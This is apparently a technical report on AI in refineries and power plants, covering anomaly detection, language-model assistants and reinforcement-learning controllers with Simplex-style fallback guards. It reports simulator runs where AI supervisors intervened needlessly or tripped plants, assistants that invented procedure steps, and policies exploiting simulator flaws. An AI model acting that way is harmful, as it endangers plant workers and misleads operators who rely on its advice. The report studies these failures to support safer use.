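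A detector can also test for a bad sensor by leaving out each one in turn. If the remaining sensors agree once it leaves out the pressure transmitter, the transmitter is probably faulty. If they disagree whichever sensor it leaves out, the process has probably changed. This works only where the sensors' measurements overlap enough to be checked against each other. Two transmitters on the same blocked pipe may give the same wrong reading, and a sensor that had drifted before the detector was trained will look normal. A material balance or a gauge in the field provides a check that does not depend on the model.

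The evidence becomes harder to interpret over time because the control loop acts on the false reading and disturbs the real process. In the simulation, the pressure sensor's bias first appeared mainly as a rise in $Q$, and the larger response in $T^2$ came much later. The detector should therefore save the first few minutes of data for whoever investigates the alert.

### Why most alarms from a good detector can be false

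Suppose a detector checks the column once a minute, and on 0.1% of checks it gives a false positive, an alert when nothing is wrong. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the number of false alarms is

$$525{,}600 \times 0.001 \approx 526$$

If five real faults occur during the year and the detector catches them all, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{5}{5+526} \approx 0.0094$$

or less than 1%. A supplier could truthfully call this detector 99.9% accurate, because it gives the right result on 99.9% of its checks. Checking more often makes the problem worse. At one check a second, the same false-positive rate would produce about 31,500 false alarms a year.

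ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, or 144 a day, as very likely to be acceptable, and about twice that as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood. Engineers should confirm these figures in the edition their plant uses.

The detector in this example adds only 1.4 false alarms a day, well within the limits, but a hundred such detectors would add 144 a day and use up the whole allowance, leaving no room for ordinary alarms. The limits also apply to the total number of alarms, whether true or false. A plant could therefore meet them comfortably while more than 99% of its AI alarms were false, and its operators would have good reason to ignore the next one.

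A persistence rule, which requires several results in a row above the threshold, can remove many false alarms. It removes fewer than a simple calculation suggests, because noise or a small shift in the process can last several minutes. Suppose each false result has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The 526 false results then form about 263 runs, and a quarter of these last at least three checks.

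| Rule | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every result above the threshold | 526 | 0.9% | None |
| Alarm after three in a row | 66 | 7% | 2 minutes |
| Alarm after ten in a row | About 0.5 | 91% | 9 minutes |

The last rule would suit a slow fault, such as a gradually fouling heat exchanger. It would be useless for the loss of cooling water in the Malaysian column, where the relief valves open after about nine minutes. Engineers should therefore set the rule separately for each kind of fault, using the plant's own data to measure how long false results last. Raising the threshold has a similar trade-off, since it reduces false alarms but leaves more small faults undetected.

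Grouping alerts helps when one fault causes many of them. A stuck transmitter can spoil the estimate for every sensor that the model predicts from it, so the operator may receive twenty alerts for one broken instrument. A better display would show one message and list the sensors that contribute most to the change. In the tests by Vyas and Mercangöz, these contributions pointed to the affected equipment. When the reflux pump failed, for example, the main contributions came from the amount of liquid in the reflux drum and the output of the top-temperature controller.

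The plant also needs to review its alarms, a process called alarm rationalisation. For each alarm, staff write down the likely cause, the action the operator should take and the time available. If nobody can name an action, the message does not belong on the operator's alarm list. The same review should cover every false AI alert, so that engineers can correct the threshold or retrain the model.

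### The Port Arthur coker pilot

One of the few refinery trials with published figures took place at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. TotalEnergies and Honeywell began it in October 2024 on the delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Thomas Klein, who works in process control at the refinery, presented the results at a Honeywell user conference in June 2026. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) describes four uses:

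| Use | Start | Reported result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting dips in steam pressure | May 2025 | Predictions 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before; operators acted on at least two alerts | The trial closed after a year |
| Predicting coke-drum levels and cycles | July 2025 | 75% accuracy | TotalEnergies did not keep it |
| Predicting when heater tubes need cleaning | July 2025 | About 75% accuracy | Klein sees strong potential for scheduling |
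| Alarm guidance | January 2026 | Guidance for more than 300 tags, approved by plant experts | Operators are using it in an extended evaluation |

A tag is the name of one measurement or device in the control system.

The steam predictions were meant to warn operators before a costly compressor trip. Power fluctuations disturbed the boilers, the steam pressure fell, and the turbine-driven compressor tripped, which could shut down the unit and send gas to the flare. Operators could prevent the trip by cutting steam to less important equipment, but they often had too little time. The first model gave limited warning, and the developers improved it by adding signals such as how fast the pressure was changing, how much it fluctuated and how close it was to the threshold.

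Ten minutes is enough for an operator to check other readings and shed some load, so the result is useful if the warnings are reliable, but the published figures do not establish that they are. An earlier article, Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025), reports that the model warned of five pressure dips, on average 12 minutes ahead. Neither article gives the number of missed dips or false warnings. Even if the model caught every dip in that period, five is a small sample. A model that catches only 55% of dips would catch five in a row about once in twenty tries.

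Some of the measures are also unclear. Klein said that accuracy "increased by 85%", which could mean that it rose to 85% or by 85% from a baseline he did not give. He put the average gain in warning time at about 18 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a range of 10 to 18. The reference point for warning time also varies. Klein compared the predictions with earlier practice, while the companies, in a statement in Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell and TotalEnergies pilot AI assisted control room*, measured the 12 minutes from an alarm incident and called the results preliminary.

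The 2025 article credits the warnings with preventing compressor shutdowns. To support that claim, the companies would have to show that the compressor would have tripped without the warnings, perhaps by comparing similar dips before and after the model was introduced. Operators acted on two alerts, which shows that they were willing to use the tool, but not how much it improved the outcome.

The drum and heater models both reached about 75%, but TotalEnergies treated them differently. A coker fills one drum while operators clear the coke from another, and the decision to switch drums depends on conditions that the drum model did not include. Heater tubes need cleaning only about once a month, so a prediction that is off by a day can still help staff plan the work. However, the heater figure may rest on very few events. By November 2025, the team had tested the model on only one cleaning,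 and because the model updates every two hours, or about 350 times in a cycle of 28 to 30 days, hundreds of predictions could relate to that cleaning.

AI models prepare the alarm guidance offline from past alarms, the operators' responses to them and the plant's piping and instrument diagrams, and TotalEnergies' own experts approved it. Operators therefore do not have to judge new text during an upset. Klein reported that new operators benefited most, because experienced ones can often anticipate an alarm from the state of the process. The experts still have to check that past responses were good ones, since a plant's history can include bad habits that happened not to cause an accident.

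All of these results come from the refinery's owner and the supplier, who were reporting on their own project, partly at the supplier's events. Klein's account is more credible because he admitted that one model had not proved worthwhile and warned that the system is "not plug-and-play and needs support". An independent evaluation would still need the full list of alerts and pressure dips.

### Measured results in power generation

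The clearest measured case in power generation comes from a floating wind turbine, a simpler machine than a steam or gas station. *Diagnostic Digital Twin for Anomaly Detection in Floating Offshore Wind Energy* (2024) describes a neural network that learned the normal temperatures of the turbine's generator. The network's error for the rotor temperature crossed the threshold twice. The detection software classified one crossing as extended reheating and raised an alert only for the other. The turbine stopped 7.8 hours after the alert and stayed out of service for 4.2 days.

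The detector produced no false positives, and the results held when the researchers trained the network two more times. The rotor temperature revealed the problem 94 minutes before the temperature of the stator, the stationary part of the generator. Nearly eight hours' warning could give staff time to reduce the load or plan a repair. But the study covered only one fault on one turbine, so it cannot establish how often the detector would miss a fault. A steam station also has many more operating states, including start-ups in which almost every temperature is changing.

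Nuclear plants have even fewer real faults to learn from. In *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a review for the Swedish regulator, Håkansson and Blackett (2025) note that most earlier applications suited only specific, detailed scenarios. They list data quality, data quantity, and testing models under different conditions among the main challenges.

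A shared test on real reactor data may soon provide better figures. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* has asked participants to distinguish two types of shutdown at Purdue University's research reactor, using signals recorded every second. One task measures how soon after a shutdown a model can identify its type. The organisers will assess both correct answers and false positives, and expect a draft report in December 2026. The test should allow a fair comparison between methods, though recognising a shutdown that has already begun is easier than detecting a fault that might lead to one.

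### Language-model assistants and their sources

A detector may find that the level in the reflux drum is abnormal, but the operator still has to decide what to do. Language-model assistants try to help by finding the relevant procedure or a similar event in the alarm history. Their usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software first cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the operator's question in the same way and compares the two:

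$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the question and $d$ is the embedding of a passage. The software gives the language model the passages that match the question most closely, and the model uses them to write an answer. The answer can be wrong if the search returns the wrong passage, or if the model misreads the passage or adds to it.

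Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, measured such errors using manuals from the shipbuilder Fincantieri. Like refinery manuals, these contain hundreds of similar procedures for pumps, valves and compressors. The researchers asked about each of 25 problems in four ways, using either the manual's own terms or everyday synonyms, with or without the name of the right document. They then read the answers from the best of three models small enough to run on the company's own computers.

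| Question | All steps | Some steps | Wrong | Wrong when the procedure was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact terms, document named | 64% | 28% | 8% | 52% |
| Loose terms, document named | 48% | 16% | 36% | 52% |
| Exact terms, no document named | 44% | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| Loose terms, no document named | 24% | 20% | 56% | 72% |

Each figure comes from only 25 questions, so the 8% is two wrong answers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 26%. The effect of wording is much larger. An operator in an upset is unlikely to remember the manual's exact terms and may ask the kind of question that produced 56% wrong answers. An assistant could avoid some of these errors by searching with the alarm's tag, which identifies the equipment exactly, instead of waiting for the operator to describe the problem.

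The search was often at fault. The four passages it returned included the correct one only 41% of the time with exact terms and 19% with loose terms. A larger language model would probably write better answers, but it would still depend on the search to find instructions that exist only in the plant's own documents.

The last column shows the results when the researchers removed the correct procedure from the manual but left the symptoms. The model still answered, and more than half of its answers were wrong. Rossi and colleagues see some value in this ability to adapt a similar procedure, because nearly half of the answers were at least partly useful in the easier cases. Adapting a procedure may be reasonable when an engineer has an hour to investigate. In a control room, an invented step could lead someone to open the wrong valve, so the assistant should report only that it has found no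 procedure.

Outdated documents cause a different error, which a citation does not reveal. The Malaysian refinery's procedure now requires the operator to isolate the column within two minutes of the alarm. If the older version remained in the search index, an assistant could quote and cite it correctly but omit the time limit. The plant should therefore index only approved current versions, remove each old version on the day its replacement takes effect, and show the revision date beside each answer. Alarm history needs similar care because a response that was right last year may be wrong after engineers change a trip setting or move a valve.

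The assistant can change too. Emerson describes its power-plant adviser as "continuously improving" through plant data and users' interactions. A plant that buys such a product should ask exactly what changes, and repeat its tests whenever a change could affect the assistant's answers.

Limiting the information given to a language model can reduce invention. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that explained alarms for a small modular process plant. The model received only the fault, the equipment and the required action from a knowledge graph, a database of how the plant's parts and faults are connected. The researchers found no invented equipment or faults in the explanations, but their review was qualitative and gave no error rate. An error in the graph would also appear in the explanation, so engineers must keep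 the graph as accurate as the procedures.

Models may also lack general engineering knowledge. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave a model that runs on one workstation 14 past papers from the fundamentals exam for American reactor operators. The model answered 52% of the 697 questions correctly and passed none of the papers, which have a pass mark of 80%. After the researchers trained it on similar questions and let it search reference handbooks, it scored about 80% overall and passed eight papers. The exam doesn't cover emergency procedures or any particular plant's rules, so even a perfect score would not show that the model can guide an alarm response.

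### Simulator tests of diagnosis and advice

Researchers can use simulators to test whether a language model copes with a fault as it develops. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), Khalid Alhazmi of the chemical company SABIC ran four versions of an AI supervisor on a standard simulated chemical plant. Each version faced 13 situations three times, for a total of 156 runs. The models could act on the plant through a limited set of commands, with no operator involved. Three runs ended in a trip.

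The models named the correct cause in 74% to 85% of runs, depending on the version. This measure is generous because a model could give up to 12 diagnoses in a run, and only one had to be right. The final diagnosis was consistently less accurate. An operator who received several different diagnoses would not know which to believe. In one run, a model replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one and then tripped the plant.

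The models also intervened unnecessarily in 42 of the 60 runs where the ordinary controls could handle the disturbance alone. Only one of these interventions caused a trip. If the models had been advising an operator instead, the operator would have received needless advice in 70% of the 60 runs. Persistence rules are meant to reduce this kind of false alarm.

The best language model found the cause in all 15 test runs that threatened a trip. A simple table of rules kept the plant running just as well but found the cause in only 2 of them. This suggests that a language model's main contribution could be explaining faults, while simple rules handle the immediate response.

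A correct alarm can still lead to bad advice. In one scenario that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, an AI agent lowered the level target for a leaking reflux drum. The level controller then drew more liquid out of the drum, and the plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without the agent. An operator who followed the same advice would have lost nearly two-thirds of the time available to deal with the leak.

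Tests on equipment closer to a nuclear control room are still too small to give error rates. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports one start-up exercise in which a language model read 31 measurements and correctly attributed the lack of power to inserted control rods. The model also flagged impossible readings such as negative flows, which a fixed rule could also catch. *NuHF Claw* (2026) tested a procedure assistant on a full reactor simulator, but with only three graduate students.

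Slow responses are another obstacle to live advice. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while their agents worked, but a real column would keep running. The average decision took between 8 seconds and nearly 7 minutes, depending on the model and the checks on its proposals. Where an operator has only two minutes to respond, the plant should display a short instruction that its experts have already approved, as Port Arthur does for its coker alarms, and use the language model only for less urgent questions.

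## Letting AI adjust the process

An operator can reject bad advice, but a learned controller that moves a valve has already acted by the time anyone sees its decision. Its safety therefore depends on how engineers trained it and on the equipment that limits what it can do. AI now controls equipment this way in chemical plants, refineries, gas plants and power stations, and has done so in some coal-fired boilers since the 1990s.

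### How a learned controller differs from PID and APC

A PID controller follows one formula with three constants, and an engineer can usually work out why it moved a valve. It suits a single measurement and a single valve. Yokogawa (2022) says that PID performs poorly when several disturbances occur together or the target changes often, so operators take over by hand.

At each step, APC uses its model of the process to search for the targets with the best predicted result. According to Yokogawa, APC has trouble with rapid vaporisation, large changes in the feed and changes to machinery.

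A reinforcement-learning controller does most of its searching before it reaches the plant. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t)$$

The state $s_t$ is the set of readings the controller receives at step $t$, such as the level, the feed flow and the outside temperature. The action $a_t$ is the set of valve positions or targets it sends back. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes policies for coal-fired boilers that take in 100 to 170 values and choose 30 to 50 actions. Engineers cannot read a policy that large the way they read the three constants of a PID controller.

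Training usually happens on a simulator, because trial and error on a real column would be dangerous. After each action, the simulator calculates what the column would do over the next few minutes, and the reward formula scores the result.

### Choosing the reward

Suppose a distillation column gets its heat partly from steam and partly from another unit's waste heat, which varies. Heat boils liquid out of the bottom of the column, so the level there rises when heat is short. The controller must keep this level at 50% of its range while using as little steam as possible. A simple reward is

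$$r_t = -w\,(L_t-50)^2 - S_t$$

Here $L_t$ is the level in percent, $S_t$ is the steam flow in tonnes per hour, and $w$ is a weight the engineers choose. Both terms are penalties, so the best policy has the smallest total. The table compares three possible policies under three weights.

| Policy | Usual level error | Steam (t/h) | Penalty, $w=0.001$ | Penalty, $w=0.01$ | Penalty, $w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
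| Adds steam as soon as the level moves | 2 points | 10 | 10.00 | 10.04 | **10.40** |
| Waits briefly for waste heat | 5 points | 9 | 9.03 | **9.25** | 11.50 |
| Waits a long time for waste heat | 20 points | 8 | **8.40** | 12.00 | 48.00 |

With the smallest weight, training would select the policy that lets the level vary by 20 points. That policy has the best score and uses the least steam, but it leaves the operator much less margin when the feed suddenly changes.

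Even the sensible-looking middle weight can allow a rare danger. Suppose a variant of the second policy saves another half a tonne of steam an hour but lets the level reach 95% for one hour a month. That hour adds a penalty of $0.01 \times 45^2$, or about 20, while the steam saved over a 720-hour month removes 360. Training would therefore select the variant, even though it almost fills the bottom of the column once a month. A penalty of 1,000 for each hour above 80% would reverse the ranking, provided the simulator includes whatever causes the level to rise.

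The formula also omits product purity, so training could select a policy that saves steam by making a less pure product. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Japanese institute that developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, says designing the reward function is the key to reinforcement learning.

The Baldwin coal-fired station in Illinois shows how much these priorities matter. Its optimisers used neural networks and other methods to balance several objectives. In *Demontration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex*, the supplier, NeuCo, reports a 12% to 14% reduction in nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, against a target of 5%. But the station's heat rate, the fuel energy it needs per unit of electricity, improved by only about 0.7% against a target of 1.5%. NeuCo attributes the shortfall largely to ranking stable combustion and lower NOx above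 heat rate.

Zhan and colleagues rewarded their policy for combustion efficiency, weighted 0.8, and NOx reduction, weighted 0.2. They measured violations of the load, pressure and temperature limits separately from the reward and required their expected total to stay below a threshold. This prevents the policy from trading a violation directly for efficiency, but it can still permit a short, severe violation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) distinguishes cumulative constraints like this one from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every moment. A vessel's pressure limit is instantaneous, so the plant needs to enforce it outside the policy as well.

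### When the simulator is wrong

A good reward is of little use if the simulator responds differently from the plant. Suppose the controller corrects a high level by opening a drain valve by 0.9 points for each point of error, and closes it in the same way when the level is low. If one point of opening changes the level by $g$ points before the next decision, the error follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-0.9g)\,e_t$$

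In the simulator, $g$ is 1, so each decision removes 90% of the error. The real valve passes 2.5 times as much liquid, so $g$ is 2.5.

| Decision | Error in the simulator | Error in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −19.5 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 24.4 |

The policy earned an almost perfect score in training, but in the plant each correction overshoots by more than the last. A more cautious policy that opens the valve by 0.5 points for each point of error would settle in both the simulator and the plant. Engineers can favour cautious policies by training on many versions of the simulator, each with a slightly different valve, feed or delay.

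Training also tends to produce policies that exploit a simulator's mistakes. If the simulator leaves out flooding, for example, very high vapour flows will appear to have no drawback, and the highest-scoring policy may use them. Engineers may find the error hard to spot because the policy looks like an unusually clever way to run the column.

Zhan and colleagues faced this problem because they had no accurate simulator of a coal-fired boiler. They trained their own on one to two years of plant records, then used two checks to limit the effect of its errors. The first added small random changes to the simulator's inputs and discarded predictions that changed too much. The second reduced the reward for situations that were rare in the records. These checks keep the policy closer to known conditions, but can also keep it closer to the operators' old habits. In tests on simulated robots, accepting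 more of the doubtful predictions made the results worse where the simulator was poor.

### Fixed limits around the controller

Neither the reward nor the simulator is fully reliable, so the plant needs a guard that works regardless of which policy the training produces. The table shows such a guard for the AI that sets a column's reflux. The settings are illustrative, and engineers would derive their own from the plant's process safety time, which is the time from a fault to the hazardous event.

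| Part of the guard | Example setting | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Output limits | Reflux between 50 and 90 tonnes an hour | A target that is far too high or low |
| Rate limit | A change of at most 2 tonnes an hour each minute | Sudden jumps and fast swings |
| Input checks | Reject a reading that is outside the instrument's range, over two minutes old or more than 5% away from a second sensor | Many missing, old or faulty readings |
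| Watchdog timer | Switch to the fallback if the AI's counter has not advanced for three minutes | A program that has crashed or frozen |
| Run-time monitor | Switch to the fallback while it can still keep one tonne in the drum | A target that is within limits but wrong for the present conditions |

The rate limit should apply only to the AI. If the reflux can change by only 2 tonnes an hour each minute, lowering it from 90 to 50 tonnes an hour takes 20 minutes, and the drum could run dry before a correct command took full effect. The fallback and the operator need to be able to change it faster.

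A failed input check needs a planned response too. If the guard replaces a missing temperature with its last value, the AI may run on old data for hours. A short gap may be harmless, but after a set time the DCS should switch to the fallback and display the reason to the operator.

### A simple controller that takes over

The run-time monitor in the table follows a design called Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a software architecture for process control that needs high assurance. It pairs an advanced controller that has not been fully verified with a simple, fully verified one, and a monitor selects which has control.

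*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the process safe or bring it back to safety. It does not have to match the AI's performance. For the reflux drum, it could be an ordinary level controller that lowers the reflux until the drum stops emptying. The product would be less pure for a while, but the pump would not run dry.

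*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in simplified form is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{AI}} & \text{if the predicted next state is safe} \\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A drum that still contains liquid is not necessarily in a safe state, because the fallback needs time to act. Suppose the product flow is already zero and the reflux exceeds the condensing vapour by $d$ tonnes an hour. The monitor checks once a minute, and the fallback can lower the reflux by 5 tonnes an hour each minute. To keep one tonne in the drum, the fallback must take over when the drum's contents fall to

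$$M = 1 + \frac{d}{60} + \frac{d^2}{600}$$

tonnes. The second term is the liquid lost in the minute before the next check, and the third is the liquid lost while the fallback lowers the reflux.

| Vapour condensing (t/h) | Reflux (t/h) | Shortfall, $d$ (t/h) | Fallback must take over at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 1.3 tonnes |
| 70 | 90 | 20 | 2.0 tonnes |
| 50 | 90 | 40 | 4.3 tonnes |

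Always switching to the fallback at two tonnes would be early enough in the first two cases but much too late in the third. If condensation fell below about 46 tonnes an hour with the reflux at 90, even the normal five tonnes in the drum would not give the fallback enough time. The engineers would then have to lower the reflux limit, let the fallback act faster or rely on the pump's trip. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that the switching rule has to suit each use, so the engineers would have to repeat the calculation for another column.

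*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to justify trust in the fallback. Engineers can verify it in advance, together with the monitor and switching logic. Alternatively, software can check the fallback's plan during operation and always keep the latest safe plan ready. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that the second method can be safe even when the fallback is itself a neural network. They applied it to groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. For a refinery, the first method seems better, because most columns already have a conventional controller that engineers understand, and the second method needs a model good enough to predict the column's behaviour.

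Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex design can give the advanced controller freedom only where engineers have shown that the fallback controller can recover. They widened this region for a mobile robot by switching between several fallback controllers. They also warn that safety filters, which correct an unsafe command instead of replacing the controller, can make the output chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

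A Simplex design could have a similar problem if the AI regained control as soon as the drum began to refill and then drained it again. The plant can avoid this by keeping the fallback in control for a set period, perhaps 30 minutes, and requiring the operator's approval before the AI resumes.

### What the guard cannot catch

A stuck transmitter can defeat the guard, just as it can defeat an alarm that uses the same reading. If the drum's level reading sticks at five tonnes while vapour condenses at 80 tonnes an hour and the AI's reflux target is 90 tonnes an hour, the monitor calculates that the drum is safe, but the drum's true contents fall to one tonne in 24 minutes. The rise in the cooling water's temperature gives a separate estimate of how much vapour is condensing, which the DCS could compare with the reflux and the level.

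The monitor's prediction can also be wrong. The drum calculation holds condensation constant until the next check, but condensation would fall if the cooling water suddenly failed. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* warns that a safety layer based on a simplified linear model may confine the policy to the wrong region. Engineers who build the training simulator and the monitor from the same model could therefore introduce the same error into both.

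The AI can cause harm while staying within the limits. It might move a valve so often that it wears out early, or gradually foul a heat exchanger that no limit protects. If the reflux valve sticks, switching to the fallback controller does not help, because both controllers use that valve. The independent trips and relief valves must be able to protect the column even when the AI and its whole guard are not working.

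### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

The best-documented example of this approach is a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that his team did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well, so it looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work. The AI gained control in stages, according to Yokogawa's announcements and Control Global's report of his talk, which Yokogawa sponsored.

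| Stage | What the team did | What the stage could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Built a dynamic model of the plant and trained the AI on it | Policies that fail in simulated conditions |
| Engineering review | Checked the AI's choices against past and live data, including past problems | Strange actions, or no clear energy benefit |
| Six months of manual entry | Operators reviewed the AI's values and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS | Differences between the simulator and the real column |
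| 35 days of closed-loop control | Let the AI control the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022 | How the column behaves when nobody screens the AI's decisions |
| Routine use | Kept the AI in service for more than four years | The effects of seasons, feed changes and maintenance |

If engineers could not explain the AI's behaviour during the review, they resumed training it. This strict rule could reject a real improvement, but it is sensible because a simulator error can look like one.

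The months of manual entry probably did the most to reduce risk before the AI took control, because operators could test the model on the real process and still refuse any value it suggested. But they entered only the values they accepted, so this stage could not show how the column would respond to the AI's worst suggestions. That is one reason to keep the limits and alarms in place afterwards, as ENEOS Materials did. The AI worked within rule-based limits, the existing interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to conventional control.

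During the 35 days, nobody had to take over and the column made no off-specification product, although such a short period is weak evidence about rare failures. The AI later kept working as outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the plant kept using the same model after making modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Sakura reported no model-related problems in more than four years.

Yokogawa says the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. A footnote limits the comparison to steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not describe the whole plant's steam use. The comparison also does not show how much of the saving required AI, because operators had moved the valves every 15 minutes and a new conventional controller that moved them more often might have achieved part of it.

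### The Fadhili gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses several reinforcement-learning agents from Yokogawa to help remove acid gases from natural gas. A liquid amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, then steam heats the amine to drive off these gases so that the plant can reuse it. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports that the companies introduced the agents in three phases, one part of the unit at a time, until the agents controlled its core process.

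In October 2025, Yokogawa announced initial results showing that amine and steam use had fallen by 10% to 15% and electricity use by around 5%. These figures are provisional because the companies were still evaluating the results in detail at the time, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*.

Fadhili is a harder test than a single column. Using too little amine or steam can leave hydrogen sulphide, a highly toxic gas, in the product, so agents rewarded for saving them also need a firm limit on gas quality. The agents also affect each other. If one reduces the steam, the amine returns less clean, and the agent that controls absorption has to respond. Agents that work well alone could still cause swings when run together, which is a good reason to add them in phases.

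### Closed-loop AI in refineries

The oil company ENEOS, which bought the business that became ENEOS Materials, uses a different AI at its Kawasaki refinery. It developed the system with the Japanese company Preferred Networks. ENEOS (2024) says the AI has run a crude distillation unit with 930 sensors continuously since January 2024, monitoring 24 important factors and adjusting 13 valves at once. The AI also handles changes from one crude oil to another, when the old settings may no longer suit the column.

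ENEOS claims better stability and efficiency than manual operation but gives no figure for the savings. The companies first used the approach on a butadiene extraction unit at the same site. The AI on that unit adjusts nine valves and has run continuously since January 2023, after a two-day trial and repeated tests, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023).

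Other refineries let AI set targets while conventional controllers keep moving the valves. Imubit, an American supplier, says its software sends new targets to the existing APC or DCS every minute, within limits set by the plant's engineers. PTQ (2025) describes its use on a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter substances from petrol components, where throughput rose by 2%. PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* repeats the company's claim of more than 90 closed-loop applications in large processing plants. If that number is right, closed-loop AI is much more common than the few published cases suggest, but the count does not show how many applications are still running.

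### Closed-loop AI in power stations

Coal-fired power stations have decades of experience with letting software adjust the process. EPRI's *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a survey for the American electricity industry's research institute, estimated that 280 to 300 US coal-fired boilers had installed optimisation software since the early 1990s, but that only 100 to 130 were still using it, all in closed loop. Much of the installed software used neural networks.

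Some stations dropped their optimisers after adding pollution-control equipment, which made cleaner combustion a lower priority. Others dropped them after changing their coal or hardware because they thought recalibration would cost too much. About 65 installations had never run in closed loop and fell out of use when their supplier closed. EPRI based its estimate on 15 utilities with about 100 units in total, so the totals are approximate. Even so, most of these systems had not lasted, which makes the four years at ENEOS Materials more notable.

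A later project at a US coal-fired boiler ran from 2019 to 2023. *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping*, the University of Utah's final report to the US Department of Energy, reports an efficiency gain of about 2% over operation without optimisation, and NOx emissions at least 10% lower than with a simpler optimiser. Temperature stability improved by 12% on average and by "as much as 58%", but the average is more useful to an operator. The university led the work, though the company that sells the software took part.

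At the Jeffrey coal-fired station in the United States, a Siemens Energy optimiser works on top of the existing DCS. Turbomachinery Magazine's *AI, ML Talks at POWERGEN 2024 with Siemens Energy, Jeffrey Energy Center* (2024) reports that the optimiser reduced the water sprayed to cool superheated steam by 85%. The optimiser also keeps learning from live data. This helps it adapt as coal and equipment change, but the model in use may differ from the one engineers tested. TR 5469 allows learning in service only where the AI cannot affect a safety function. A combustion optimiser might not meet that condition, because its fuel and air settings can change how often a boiler's safety system has to act.

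Some AI systems for boilers advise operators instead of running closed-loop control. DeepThermal is in use at four Chinese power stations, where operators apply its recommendations themselves. In tests lasting 1 to 1.5 hours at one station, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%. Zhan and colleagues compared results before and after the advice, so other changes during the tests could have contributed.

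The main gas-turbine example is the Jebel Ali power and desalination complex in Dubai, where an AI controller runs on 14 turbines. DEWA, the utility that owns the complex, reports in its announcement *Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW* (2026) that the controller added about 28.9 megawatts of capacity, or roughly 2 megawatts per turbine. It also reports better combustion stability but gives no figure. A second closed-loop system at the complex, from DEWA and Siemens Energy, manages whole power blocks. Dubai Media Office's *DEWA and Siemens Energy Launch Phase Two of AI Plant Intelligent Controller* (2025) credits the first phase of that system with a 2.2% improvement in efficiency and fuel savings.

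### Why savings do not show that a controller is safe

Nearly all of these results come from the company that sells the AI, the company that uses it, or both.

| Plant | What the AI adjusts | Reported benefit | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Japan | Two valves on a butadiene column | 40% less steam than manual control | Operator and supplier |
| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Acid-gas removal | 10–15% less amine and steam; evaluation unfinished when announced | Operator and supplier |
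| Kawasaki refinery, Japan | 13 valves on a crude distillation unit | Better stability and efficiency; no savings figure | Operator and developer |
| Refinery debutaniser | Targets for existing controls | 2% more throughput | Supplier and refinery |
| US coal-fired boiler | Combustion settings | About 2% better efficiency | University, with the supplier taking part |
| Jeffrey coal-fired station, US | Combustion settings | 85% less superheat spray | Operator and supplier |
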